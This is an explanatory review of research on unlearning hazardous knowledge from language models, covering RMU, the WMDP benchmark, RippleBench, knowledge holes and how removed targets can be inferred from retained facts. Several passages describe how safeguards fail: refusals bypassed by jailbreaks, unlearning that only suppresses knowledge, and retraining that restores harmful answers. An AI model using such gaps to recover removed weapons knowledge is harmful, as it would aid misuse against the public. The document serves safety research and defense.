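# Does removing one hazardous capability from an AI model expose or strengthen related ones?

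## Removal, neighbors and the three views

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text. Some of that text covers things developers would rather keep out of the models, such as how to make a virus spread more easily or how to break into a power grid's computers. Researchers have therefore developed ways to remove selected knowledge or skills from a model while keeping the rest. The *target* is the knowledge or skill someone sets out to remove. A *neighbor* is related knowledge that nobody chose to remove.

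Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) ask in *RippleBench* whether a model that unlearns anthrax also gets worse at answering questions about flu, vaccines and basic immunology. Such a loss would matter to a doctor who uses the model. Alternatively, the model's knowledge of flu might remain intact and include enough general microbiology for a determined user to recover what was removed about anthrax, or that knowledge of flu might become easier to extract.

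### Four kinds of removal

The most literal way to remove a capability is to delete the relevant documents from the training data and train a new model from scratch. Researchers often call this the "gold standard", because data that a model was never trained on cannot have shaped its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) deliberately keep the phrase in quotation marks in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, because someone has to decide which documents count as relevant, and because models generalize. For example, an image model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman may still draw something very like him.

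Retraining is also expensive, so public experiments with it use fairly small models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used models with 6.9 billion weights. Its filter searched every document for terms from a blocklist on dangerous biology. The strict version removed documents with two or more of these terms, about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last phase of training, and those classified as harmless were restored.

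*Knowledge editing* changes one fact at a time in a finished model. The editor first has to find where the model stores the fact. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, causal tracing, which swaps the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while reading) at one layer after another to see which swaps change the answer most. Editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT then rewrite weights in those layers. An edit usually replaces the old answer with a new one rather than leaving a blank.

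*Unlearning* is further training meant to make a finished model behave as if it had never learned the target. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the goal as matching the outputs of a model retrained without the unwanted data, using a fraction of the computation. Most methods need two collections of text: a *forget set*, which represents the target, and a *retain set*, which represents what the model should keep.

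*Refusal training* teaches a model to decline certain requests. The model still has the underlying capability, and users can often get around the refusal with a cleverly written prompt, known as a jailbreak.

Refusal training is clearly *suppression*, because the knowledge stays in the weights and the model just stops showing it. Unlearning is harder to classify. Ren and colleagues sort its methods by whether they are meant to remove knowledge or only suppress it, but they also review evidence that many methods meant for removal work like suppression in practice. Bogen and colleagues add that both approaches tend to affect untargeted material in ways that are hard to predict.

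### How unlearning changes a model

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Its *loss* is high when it gives the true next token a low probability, and each training step adjusts the weights to lower the loss. *Gradient ascent*, the simplest unlearning method, instead raises the loss on the forget set, so each step makes that text less likely. This process has no natural stopping point, because the loss can rise without limit as the probability shrinks toward zero. After enough steps, the model can no longer write sensibly about anything.

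Ren and colleagues describe two common repairs. One brings in the retain set:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

Here λ sets how much the preserved material counts. The retain loss can be the ordinary training loss on the retain set, or a penalty on predictions that differ from the original model's.

The other repair, Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), pushes down the probability of a forget-set text less strongly as that probability falls. Let r be the text's current probability divided by its probability in the original model. Differentiating the NPO loss shows that NPO pushes 2rᵝ / (1 + rᵝ) times as hard as gradient ascent, where β is a constant that the developer picks. At the start, r is 1 and the two methods push equally hard. With β at 1, once the text is a tenth as likely as it was originally, NPO pushes about 18% as hard as gradient ascent.

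Gradient ascent and NPO both work on the model's outputs. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced *Representation Misdirection for Unlearning* (RMU), which works on the model's intermediate activations. RMU needs two copies of the model, one frozen and one to be trained. The developer picks a layer and draws a random direction **u**, a vector of length one that stays fixed throughout training.

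1. The changing copy reads a passage from the forget set. The forget loss is the squared distance between its activations at the chosen layer and the point c·**u**, averaged over the tokens. The constant c sets how large the activations should become.
2. Both copies read a passage from the retain set. The retain loss is the squared distance between the activations of the two copies, again averaged over tokens.
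3. Training reduces the sum, forget loss + α × retain loss, by changing weights in the chosen layer and the two layers before it.

After enough training steps, hazardous text produces oversized activations that point in a meaningless direction. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that later layers then can't easily use them. The model processes text similar to the retain set much as before.

The choice of retain set matters a good deal for neighboring capabilities. Li and colleagues drew their forget sets from biology papers and from technical documents on the code-sharing site GitHub. They also prepared retain sets on harmless biology and computing, but RMU worked better with general Wikipedia text, apparently because training on text too close to the target restores some of the removed knowledge. As a result, nothing in the retain loss specifically protects harmless virology, the knowledge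 nearest to the target.

Researchers disagree about whether RMU removes knowledge or only suppresses it. Ren and colleagues classify it as suppression. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the right answer from a model's activations. After RMU, the probes did only slightly better than chance, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that RMU does more than hide knowledge superficially. But they also acknowledge that a method that alters three layers may obscure knowledge more than it removes it.

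### The WMDP benchmark

Li and colleagues built both RMU and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which is now the usual test of whether hazardous knowledge has been removed. It has 3,668 questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, written by academics and technical consultants. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25% on average, and a thorough removal should bring a model down to about that level.

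RMU came fairly close. On Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, it cut the biology score from 63.7% to 31.2% and the cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%. The model's score on MMLU, an exam covering 57 academic subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Li and colleagues did not try RMU on chemistry because they were unsure that the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of general ability.

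The questions are a proxy for dangerous knowledge because a public test of real weapons knowledge would itself be a hazard. They cover knowledge that is, in Li and colleagues' words, a "precursor, neighbor, or component" of the dangerous kind. For example, questions about published research on making pathogens more transmissible stand in for the ability to design a new virus, and questions about the parts of a cyberweapon for the ability to build a whole one.

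WMDP therefore assumes that a model which loses the proxy knowledge also loses the neighboring hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues checked this with 122 biology questions they had held back as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after RMU. This gives the assumption some support, but the check covered only one model, one method and one small set of questions in the same format as the public ones.

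A model that had lost all its biology knowledge could also score well above the 25% floor if it still recognized patterns in how people write exam questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. They therefore also used a subset of 868 questions, which left out those that three other models had guessed right from the answer choices alone. A high score is also ambiguous, since a model may know the facts but lack the reasoning to combine them into a plan.

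### What counts as a neighbor

Researchers have measured closeness in several ways, and the measures do not always agree.

Logical implication is the strictest measure of relatedness. In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an example edit changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from American to Syrian. A consistent model should then also say that he mainly speaks Arabic. Researchers call such a knock-on change a *ripple effect*, though some use the term only for logically implied facts and others apply it to any related topic. A looser version counts steps in a network of facts. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links two facts when they share a person, place or thing, and follows the effects of an update up to five links away.

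Similarity of topic is a looser criterion. Rinberg and colleagues turn each Wikipedia article into a list of numbers that summarizes its content, and treat articles with similar lists as close. For the 2001 anthrax attacks, the nearest articles include one on anthrax weaponization and one on the bacterium itself. The method can also match articles that share words but not a topic. For example, it places the herbicide Agent Orange near an album of the same name and the blood orange. It also doesn't account for how the model being altered organizes its knowledge.

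A third approach examines that model's internals. For each fact, Qin and colleagues compute how much changing each weight would raise or lower the probability of the answer. If two facts depend on the same weights in the same way, changing one should change the other. Baser and colleagues compare the activations that two facts produce at a single middle layer, and call the overlap *entanglement*. In three models of 1.5 to 8 billion weights, this overlap predicted which facts an edit would disturb, with rank correlations of roughly 0.7 to 0.9, well above those for Qin and colleagues' measure. Both groups stress that they have shown a correlation but not its cause.

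A pair can be close on one measure and far apart on another. English and Chinese statements of the same fact are logically equivalent, yet Qin and colleagues found similarities mostly near zero between them in Baichuan, a bilingual model, and edits in one language carried over poorly to the other. A fact and its negation cannot both be true, but they were very close together inside GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, both models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria".

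Facts can also be linked inside a model without sharing a topic. In GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, Baser and colleagues found a cluster of 1,149 entangled facts about 397 subjects, and 88% of the links in it joined facts about different subjects. Name similarity is a weak guide to which facts affect each other. Across about 139,000 pairs of facts, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between how similar two names were and whether updating one fact spoiled the answer to the other. A finding that neighbors survived or suffered from a removal therefore applies only to the sense of "neighbor" used in that study.

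### Measuring a gain or a loss

For the size of the effect, RippleBench supplies a simple formula, the *knowledge-delta*:

knowledge-delta = performance before removal − performance after removal

A positive value is a loss in performance and a negative value is a gain. Performance can be measured with any score, though most studies use the share of multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly.

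In an invented example, a developer removes a target capability from a model, and the model's score on it falls from 65% to 30%. Before the removal, the model scored 60% on a neighbor. Three things might then happen to that neighbor.

| Topic | Before | After | Knowledge-delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 65% | 30% | 35 points |
| Neighbor falls | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Neighbor stays level | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
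| Neighbor rises | 60% | 66% | −6 points |

Guessing makes these scores understate changes in knowledge. If the model knows some answers and guesses blindly among four choices on the rest, a score of 60% means it knows about 47% of the answers, and a score of 50% means it knows about 33%. A ten-point fall in the score therefore reflects a loss of about thirteen points in knowledge. Scores also vary by chance. On a test of 100 questions, a score of 60% has a standard error of about five points, so a rise of six points could easily be luck. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about one and a half points.

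Even a real rise to 66% has two possible explanations. One is that the original model often hedged on questions about the neighbor because they resembled questions about the target, and the removal disrupted that habit. A tester who sought the best performance from each model, using worked examples in the prompt or a little extra training, might have got 70% from both. In that case, the removal added no knowledge. It only *exposed* the neighbor, meaning it made the neighbor easier to extract, elicit or detect than before.

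The neighbor is *strengthened* if the model scores higher after the removal even when the tester brings out its best performance both times, for example 70% before and 76% after. An ordinary test, run once before and once after, cannot distinguish exposure from strengthening.

Removal can expose a neighboring capability without changing its score. The score might stay at 60% while it becomes easier for an outsider to work out, from the model's answers, whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Guessing this is called *membership inference*, and it is a standard way to measure leaks of private data.

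### Three views

Researchers have given three broad answers to the question about anthrax and flu. More than one could be right, because the researchers may be talking about different neighboring capabilities.

- Removal weakens neighbors, because they share internal structure with the target and the damage spreads.
- Removal leaves neighbors intact, and a model can rebuild the target from them, as Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, argue may happen with chemical synthesis and hacking skills.
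- Removal exposes neighbors, so that material which was hard to extract or detect comes within reach, a pattern known in privacy research as the onion effect.

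## The view that removal weakens neighbors

A language model uses many of the same weights to answer questions about anthrax, flu and food hygiene, so a training step that degrades its answers about anthrax also changes its answers about the other two. On this view, removal does the most damage to the capabilities that share the most internal structure with the target.

### How a step against the target moves a neighbor

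The *gradient* of a loss is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Let **t** be the gradient of the loss on the target and **n** the gradient of the loss on a neighbor. Gradient ascent moves the weights a small distance along **t**. With a step size of η, the effect on the neighbor is

change in neighbor's loss ≈ η × (**n** · **t**)

The dot product **n** · **t** multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. The formula works because any smooth loss is nearly linear over a short enough distance, and the dot product gives its slope in the direction of the step.

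If both gradients have length one, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. It runs from 1, when they point the same way, to −1, when they point in opposite directions. A step of 0.1 then raises the target's own loss by 0.1. The loss on a neighbor with a cosine of 0.6 rises by 0.06, which makes a one-token answer about 6% less likely. With a cosine of −0.2, the loss falls by 0.02 and the answer becomes about 2% more likely. Under this formula, removal can strengthen a neighbor as well as weaken it, so the case for damage depends on related knowledge usually having a positive cosine with the target.

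Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, tracked dot products of this kind while Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-weight model, unlearned facts about invented authors. Gradient ascent harmed other data about as much as the target, or even more, and at the same time. They attribute this to the way gradient ascent lowers the logarithm of a token's probability, whose slope is one divided by the probability. Once a token has fallen from 50% to 0.5%, a given slope in its probability therefore counts a hundred times as much in the update, so even a slight overlap with other knowledge does serious harm. When they weighted each token by its own probability to counteract this, the damage to other data became much smaller than the effect on the target.

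A retain set changes the result. If **r** is the gradient of the retain loss and λ its weight, each step moves the weights along **t** − λ**r**, and the formula becomes

change in neighbor's loss ≈ η × (**n** · **t** − λ × **n** · **r**)

The neighbor gets stronger whenever λ × **n** · **r** is larger than **n** · **t**. The table uses gradients of length one, a step of 0.1 and, where there is a retain term, λ = 1.

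| Neighbor's cosine with target | Neighbor's cosine with retain set | Change in neighbor's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | no retain term | +0.06 |
| −0.2 | no retain term | −0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.02 |

In the last row the neighbor improves, although it is closely tied to the target, because the model gets extra training on similar material. If the target and the retain set have a cosine of 0.5, the target's loss still rises by 0.05, so the removal goes ahead at half speed. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, saw what was probably an extreme case of this gain when they unlearned harmful advice with three methods. Their retain set was TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and the model's score rose from 56.0% to between 57.5% and 60.7%, while the quality of its conversation fell.

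A developer can also use the dot product as a safeguard. *GRU* (2025) describes a method that adjusts the direction of each unlearning step so that, to a first approximation, the step doesn't raise the retain loss. This protects the retain set on average, but a neighboring capability unlike anything in that set can still weaken.

All of this holds only for small steps, because gradients change as the weights move. Suppose that curvature adds 3η² to the change in a neighbor's loss, where η is the step size. A step of 0.01 still strengthens the neighbor with a cosine of −0.2, because its loss changes by −0.002 + 0.0003 = −0.0017. A step of 0.1 weakens it, because its loss changes by −0.02 + 0.03 = 0.01. The unlearning runs that Wang, Zhou and colleagues studied took about 60 steps, so the sign of a cosine at the start may not predict whether a neighbor ends up stronger or weaker.

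### Gradient similarity in practice

Researchers first looked for this link in knowledge editing. In 2024, Qin and colleagues compared the gradient of an edited fact with the gradients of facts that follow from it, in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2-7B. The higher the cosine similarity between the gradients, the better the edit carried over to the related fact, with a correlation as high as 0.85. The data fell into two clusters, probably successful and failed edits, and the gap between them may account for part of the correlation.

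High cosine similarities between gradients were also associated with mistakes. After the edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, a model might answer "Syria" when asked what language he speaks. In such cases, the wrong answer's gradient was much more similar to the edit's gradient than the right answer's gradient was.

However, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between the cosine and the change in the answer's probability for facts that an edit should leave alone. Those facts are the benchmark's closest equivalent to a neighboring capability that removal might damage. The 2024 finding is therefore better evidence that intended changes spread along shared gradients than that damage spreads that way.

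Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UIPE*, tested unlearning itself. They had a language model invent 12 people with ten private attributes each, and wrote two question-answer pairs for every attribute. One was the target, such as John having diabetes, and the other was a neighbor from which a reader could infer the target, such as John needing regular insulin injections. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on both sets, then used gradient ascent to unlearn only the targets. Over ten passes through the data, the model's ROUGE-L scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answers, fell on both sets.

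Performance on the neighbors stopped falling after about the eighth pass. Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue that once the model has forgotten the target, the target's gradient no longer reflects where the model stored it, and so no longer overlaps with the neighbor's. This is an example of the small-step limit. To continue the decline, they extended the total change in the weights further in the same direction. Performance on both the target and the neighbors then fell further, and general ability fell slightly.

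The researchers wanted the neighbors to decline because they suspected that the model was inferring the targets from them. In support, they found that removal erased the targets more thoroughly from a model trained only on the targets than from one also trained on the neighbors. But the second model had also received more training on the same 12 people, which may have fixed the targets more firmly in its weights.

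The neighbors may have declined because gradient ascent tends to damage a model's language in general. The dataset had no unrelated facts about the same people for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the decline was due to their being neighbors.

### RippleBench

A benchmark that covers both near and distant topics can separate these two kinds of damage. Rinberg and colleagues built one in four steps from the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP.

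1. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, names the topic of each question, which gives 584 distinct topics.
2. A search system finds the 1,000 English Wikipedia articles closest to each topic.
3. Claude Sonnet 4 extracts facts from each article and writes five multiple-choice questions about them.
4. The researchers test a model on these questions before and after unlearning, and average the knowledge-delta at each distance from the target.

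Rinberg and colleagues used the resulting 352,961 different questions to test eight unlearning methods, including RMU, on Llama3-8B-Instruct. Gradient Difference (GradDiff) combines gradient ascent with a retain term. Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) trains the model to imitate one that lacks the knowledge. Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) trains it to withstand later attempts to restore what it lost. The other four (RMU with adversarial training, Representation Noising, Representation Rerouting and PB&J) disturb or redirect the model's internal activations.

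They measured distance by the cosine similarity between the numerical summaries of two articles and by rank, an article's place in the list of search results. For influenza B virus, the first ten places include other flu viruses, places 50 to 100 include the rhinoviruses that cause colds, and places 250 to 500 include general medical topics such as herd immunity. Articles beyond 500 are unrelated, such as one on a European missile-defense project. Rank is easy to picture, but it depends on how much Wikipedia has on a subject. Number 400 for influenza may still be about a related virus, while number 50 for the Hadza people of Tanzania may be off topic. Cosine similarity is easier to compare between topics.

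All eight methods reduced accuracy most on questions close to the removed topics. With most methods, accuracy rose with distance from those topics, especially smoothly with ELM. TAR and GradDiff caused steep drops at every distance, even on topics unrelated to biology. The smaller losses at greater distances are good evidence that removal does more damage to more closely related topics. The losses far from the target are a sign of general harm to the model, and TAR and GradDiff seem to cause a lot of it.

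Rinberg and colleagues also repeated the test on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, and the ELM and RMU curves had nearly the same height and rate of recovery as in Llama 3. They conclude that the pattern of damage depends on the method, not the model. The evidence is strongest for ELM, which they list as run on all four model families, while they list RMU only for Llama 3 and Zephyr-7B and the other six methods only for Llama 3.

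How much damage occurs also depends on when the developer stops the unlearning. Accuracy fell steadily as unlearning continued under RMU, but under ELM it dropped sharply at first and then partly recovered.

Crowd workers checked the benchmark in a study with more than 5,200 responses. They judged which of two topics was closer to a third, and agreed with the benchmark's ranking 85% to 97% of the time when one topic was very close and the other distant, but only about half the time when both were distant. The questions did not get harder or easier with distance. However, the correct answer is C in 44% of the questions and A in only 10%, so a badly damaged model that always chose C would score 44% instead of the 25% expected from random guessing. A change in the letter a model tends to choose could therefore look like a change in its knowledge.

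### The bomb-next-door gap

Unlearning weakened knowledge near the target much less than the target itself. Unlearned models did very badly on the original WMDP questions but substantially better on RippleBench questions about the closest articles, and even on differently worded questions about the same topics. Rinberg and colleagues call this the "bomb-next-door" gap. They suggest that current methods suppress particular wordings more than the underlying concepts, so a developer who checks only the WMDP score may overestimate how much a model has forgotten.

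The gap is substantially smaller when they plot accuracy against cosine similarity instead of rank. Rank spaces the topic and its nearest articles one full step apart, however similar they are, which stretches out small differences close to the topic. Neighbors that share only a word with the topic, such as blood orange for Agent Orange, also add to the gap.

The wording explanation fits some methods better than others. RMU, as Li and colleagues designed it, trains on biology papers, not on the exam questions, so it has no particular question wording to suppress. Difficulty may also contribute to the gap, because RippleBench tests facts from encyclopedia articles, which a slightly damaged model may find easier than WMDP's specialist questions. The gap is still a problem for any strong version of the view that removal weakens neighbors, since much of the knowledge close to the target survives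 even though damage does spread.

### Knowledge holes

Multiple-choice tests may also miss damage, because a model can often pick out a right answer that it could no longer write. Ko and colleagues instead had models answer open questions and had another language model grade the answers from 1 to 10. They defined a *knowledge hole* as a valid question, not covered by the forget set, that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly. They built harmless neighboring questions from keywords in the forget set. If the forget set explains how to mix a bomb, a neighboring question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking.

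The researchers tested RMU on Zephyr-7B, targeting hazardous biology, and three other methods on Mistral-7B, targeting 50 harmful requests and answers. In the table, a grade of 1 usually means an incomplete or nonsensical answer.

| Method | Average grade on neighbors, before → after | Neighbor answers graded 1 after removal | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.8 → 4.5 | 45.7% | 58.5% → 57.4% |
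| NPO with a retain term | 7.3 → 3.7 | 31.7% | 53.5% → 53.6% |
| Gradient ascent with random answers (LLMU) | 7.3 → 3.5 | 38.5% | 53.5% → 51.2% |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 7.3 → 2.3 | 75.2% | 53.5% → 51.6% |

General exam scores barely changed, but answers to questions on neighboring topics got much worse. After RMU, for instance, the model could not coherently answer a question about how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry.

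Ko and colleagues also looked for failures further from the removed topic. They used reinforcement learning to train another model to write valid questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. On the questions they kept, 98.7% of the RMU model's answers received the lowest grade, while the original model's answers averaged 7.7. Because they kept only questions that had already drawn gibberish, this result shows that a search can find such questions, but it doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use.

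The holes were difficult to repair. Ko and colleagues first trained the LLMU model further on the questions it had failed. One version of this training raised the average grade on neighbors from 3.5 to 7.5, but 10% of the model's answers to the original harmful requests became harmful again. Another version raised the grade to 7.2 but brought back harmful answers to 90% of those requests. In both cases, another search found new holes.

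They then repeated the unlearning from the start three times, each time with the failed questions in the retain set. No harmful answers came back, but the grade on neighbors swung from 3.5 to 6.1, then to 2.4, then to 4.7. Each new search also found questions that the model failed about as badly as the previous ones, with average grades around 1.1.

The make-up of the retain set may explain this. Ko and colleagues kept the set at 817 examples, so they cut the TruthfulQA examples from 817 to 117 to make room for 600 of the newly found questions and 100 questions about neighbors. By the gradient formula, a retain example protects only knowledge whose gradient points in a similar direction, so swapping examples protects some new knowledge but leaves other knowledge unprotected. They did not test this explanation, and a larger retain set might have done better. They call the pattern an "onion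 effect", but it is different from the privacy effect of that name.

### Does damage follow closeness?

Some of the loss near the target comes from the missing data rather than the removal method. For example, a model retrained without half of its couch photographs will also be worse at recognizing couches. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, therefore count only the damage beyond what such retraining causes. They studied image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain many times, and measured how close two images are by how similarly the model represents them internally.

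In one experiment, researchers used gradient ascent to remove the influence of half the couch images from a classifier that recognizes 100 kinds of object. Its accuracy on new images of all kinds was 69.6%, close to the 72.1% of a model retrained without the deleted images. But on new images of couches, its accuracy was 31.0%, compared with 49.6% for the retrained model. On the couch images it was supposed to keep, its accuracy was 66.6%, compared with 99.7%. The damage to its performance on other images also increased with their similarity to the deleted ones.

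Dolgova and Stich also proved a version of this for a simple linear model from which gradient ascent removes a single example. On average, the extra loss on a retained example grows with the square of its alignment with the deleted one, so an example half as aligned has a quarter of the extra loss. A related proof shows that after unlearning with random labels, training on all the retained data can eventually make the model match a retrained one on those examples, but not on new inputs that resemble the deleted ones. In the couch experiment, they got much closer to the retrained model by replacing the random labels with the predictions of a small model trained only on retained images near the target. Accuracy on the couch images to be kept then reached 97.4%.

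Language models show a similar pattern. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, found that the closer a retained example was to the forget set in the model's internal representations, the more the model's answer to it changed after unlearning. They also tested 15 variants of unlearning on Llama3-8B-Instruct, targeting facts about real people. The original model scored 87.6 on neighboring facts, and the unlearned models scored between 61.4 and 81.4. Their MMLU scores stayed within a point of the original. When Xu and colleagues changed their own method to sample nearby retained examples more often during training, the score on neighboring facts rose by about six points.

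The evidence from image generators is more mixed. Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026), in *I-CARE*, removed 300 concepts (100 people, 100 dog breeds and 100 kinds of scene), one at a time, from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which draws pictures from text. They used three unlearning methods, which produced 900 altered models, and checked how well each model could still draw the other 99 concepts in its group. None of their four measures of similarity predicted the damage well across all groups and methods. Even in one of the more predictable cases, the correlation was only about −0.28. Noise may explain some of the weak correlation, because a programming mistake gave the "before" and "after" pictures of people and scenes different random starting points.

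The nearest neighbor was still at particular risk in some cases. When one of the methods removed scenes, the most similar scene was among the five most damaged for 56 of the 100 targets, compared with about five expected by chance. Similarity can therefore help identify the scene most likely to be damaged, even when it is a poor predictor of damage to the others. *PreUnlearn* (2026) studies the same problem in language models, looking for signals that predict, before unlearning, which knowledge will be damaged.

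The retain set mattered more than similarity in a small test by Benitez Pereira and colleagues. They removed "football field" and scored how well pictures of other places matched their descriptions. With no sports venues in the retain set, the score fell by 15.5 points for indoor basketball courts and by 14.6 for outdoor tennis courts. With only sports venues in the retain set, it fell by less than 0.1 for basketball courts and by 0.4 for tennis courts. The test covered one target and one method, but the results fit the gradient formula well, under which a neighbor close to the target can avoid damage if it is also close to the retain set.

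### Neighbors that improved

Benitez Pereira and colleagues also looked for neighbors that benefited. For 2.7% of the removed concepts, at least one measure of similarity had a significant positive correlation with the change in picture quality, meaning that concepts more similar to the target tended to do better. The strongest case was the removal of the racing driver Michael Schumacher. The five people whose pictures improved most included another racing driver, Rubens Barrichello, but also the politician Donald Rumsfeld and the actress Ludivine Sagnier. Benitez Pereira and colleagues concede that these cases may be due to chance. With four measures of similarity for each concept and the usual 5% threshold for significance, chance alone could produce as many.

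There are better reasons to expect some individual neighbors to gain. In Dolgova and Stich's linear model, the square of the alignment gives the average damage, but the change for a single neighbor also depends on whether the model's errors on the neighbor and the target have the same sign. If the two examples are positively aligned and the model guesses too high on one and too low on the other, a small step against the target improves the neighbor. Across neighbors, these sign-dependent gains and losses nearly cancel, leaving only the damage from the squared alignment.

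RippleBench's curves are also averages, so they can hide gains on individual articles. If eight of ten articles at some distance lose 10 points each and the other two gain 15, the curve shows only a loss of 5 points. Scores for individual articles are too noisy to reveal such gains. Each article has only five questions, so a score of 60% has a standard error of about 22 points, and a real gain of 15 points on one article would be indistinguishable from chance.

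## The view that removal leaves neighbors intact and the target can be inferred from them

Much of a model's knowledge close to a removed target survives, as the bomb-next-door gap shows. A developer might welcome this, since the aim was to remove only the target. But the surviving knowledge may also lead back to it. The argument runs as follows:

1. The target follows from facts that the model still has.
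2. The model, or someone questioning it, can combine those facts.
3. Removing the target alone therefore does not make it unavailable.

### A family tree

Suppose a model has learned that Clara is the mother of both Ana and Ben, that David is their father, and that Ana and Ben are siblings. A developer then removes the last fact. The model can no longer identify Ana and Ben as siblings, but it can still name their parents, and anyone who knows what a sibling is can infer the relationship from that.

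The model can infer the sibling fact through either parent, Clara or David. To prevent both inferences, the developer has to remove at least one fact about each, so unlearning the sibling fact means removing at least three facts in total.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, use a *minimum cut* to choose which extra facts to remove. They weight each supporting fact by the model's confidence in it, then look for the set with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every route to the target. The confidences in this table are invented.

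| Supporting fact | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Clara is Ana's mother | 0.9 |
| Clara is Ben's mother | 0.6 |
| David is Ana's father | 0.7 |
| David is Ben's father | 0.8 |

The lowest-weight cut removes "Clara is Ben's mother" and "David is Ana's father", with a total weight of 1.3. If the model also stores the fact that Clara and David are married, this cut fails, because Ana's mother is then married to Ben's father and a reader would guess that the children are siblings. If the model's confidence in the marriage is 0.9, the lowest-weight cut removes the facts about who Ben's parents are, with a total weight of 1.4, even though the request didn't ask for their removal.

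### Ripple effects in edited models

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "ripple effect" to research on knowledge editing, using it strictly for changes that an edit logically implies. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, contains 4,000 edits: 2,000 recent additions to the public database Wikidata, 1,000 false facts about randomly chosen subjects, and 1,000 about popular ones. Each edit comes with roughly 19 to 27 test questions about facts at most two links away.

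The questions cover six criteria. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, for example, they check the following:

- **Logical generalization:** the brother also has Prince as a sibling.
- **Composition through the new answer:** the model can name the professions of Prince's siblings, including the new one.
- **Composition through the subject:** the model can name the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince.
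- **Aliases:** the edit also holds when a question uses Prince's full name.
- **Preservation:** Prince keeps his other siblings.
- **Relation specificity:** Prince's mother stays the same.

Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, and only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. Three methods that change a model's weights (ROME, MEMIT and MEND) averaged between 38% and 66% on models with 1.5 to 20 billion weights. The researchers also tried *in-context editing*, which states the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. On the random edits, the seven-billion-weight LLaMA model scored 48.7% with ROME and 82.5% with in-context editing.

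Scores differed widely between the criteria, which the averages don't show. Scores for aliases were at least 86.8% in every setting. On logical generalization in GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% for random subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones, which have more facts that need to change.

The in-context result supports the second premise, since the same model could draw many of the right conclusions once the fact was in its prompt. The errors give less support to the idea that neighbors stay intact, because many neighbors changed in the wrong way. When Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of LLaMA's failures after ROME edits, the model had kept its old answer in only 20.5% of them. It gave no real answer in 45% and a wrong or unrelated one in the rest.

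Later editing research, including the studies by Qin, Baser, Zhang and their colleagues, has examined the causes of these failures and traced errors further from the edit. All of this work starts with a changed fact and follows its consequences. Wang, Niu and colleagues point out that unlearning poses the reverse problem, because the developer has to start with the target and find the facts that imply it.

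### How many supporting facts have to go

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call a fact *deeply unlearned* if nobody can deduce it from the model's remaining facts with a given set of rules. A *minimal deep unlearning set* contains the target and just enough supporting facts to block every deduction. Putting any part of the set back makes the target available again. They use two measures:

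recall = facts in the minimal set that the model lost ÷ all facts in that set

accuracy = other facts that the model kept ÷ all other facts

A target can have several minimal sets, so recall uses the one the method removed most completely. In the family tree without the marriage, each minimal set has three facts, and removing only the sibling fact gives a recall of 33%.

Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules such as "a husband's child is also the wife's child". They trained four models of 1.3 to 8 billion weights on these facts, then tried to unlearn 55 of the family relationships, one at a time. Unlearning a single relationship so that it couldn't be inferred from the remaining facts could require removing more than ten facts.

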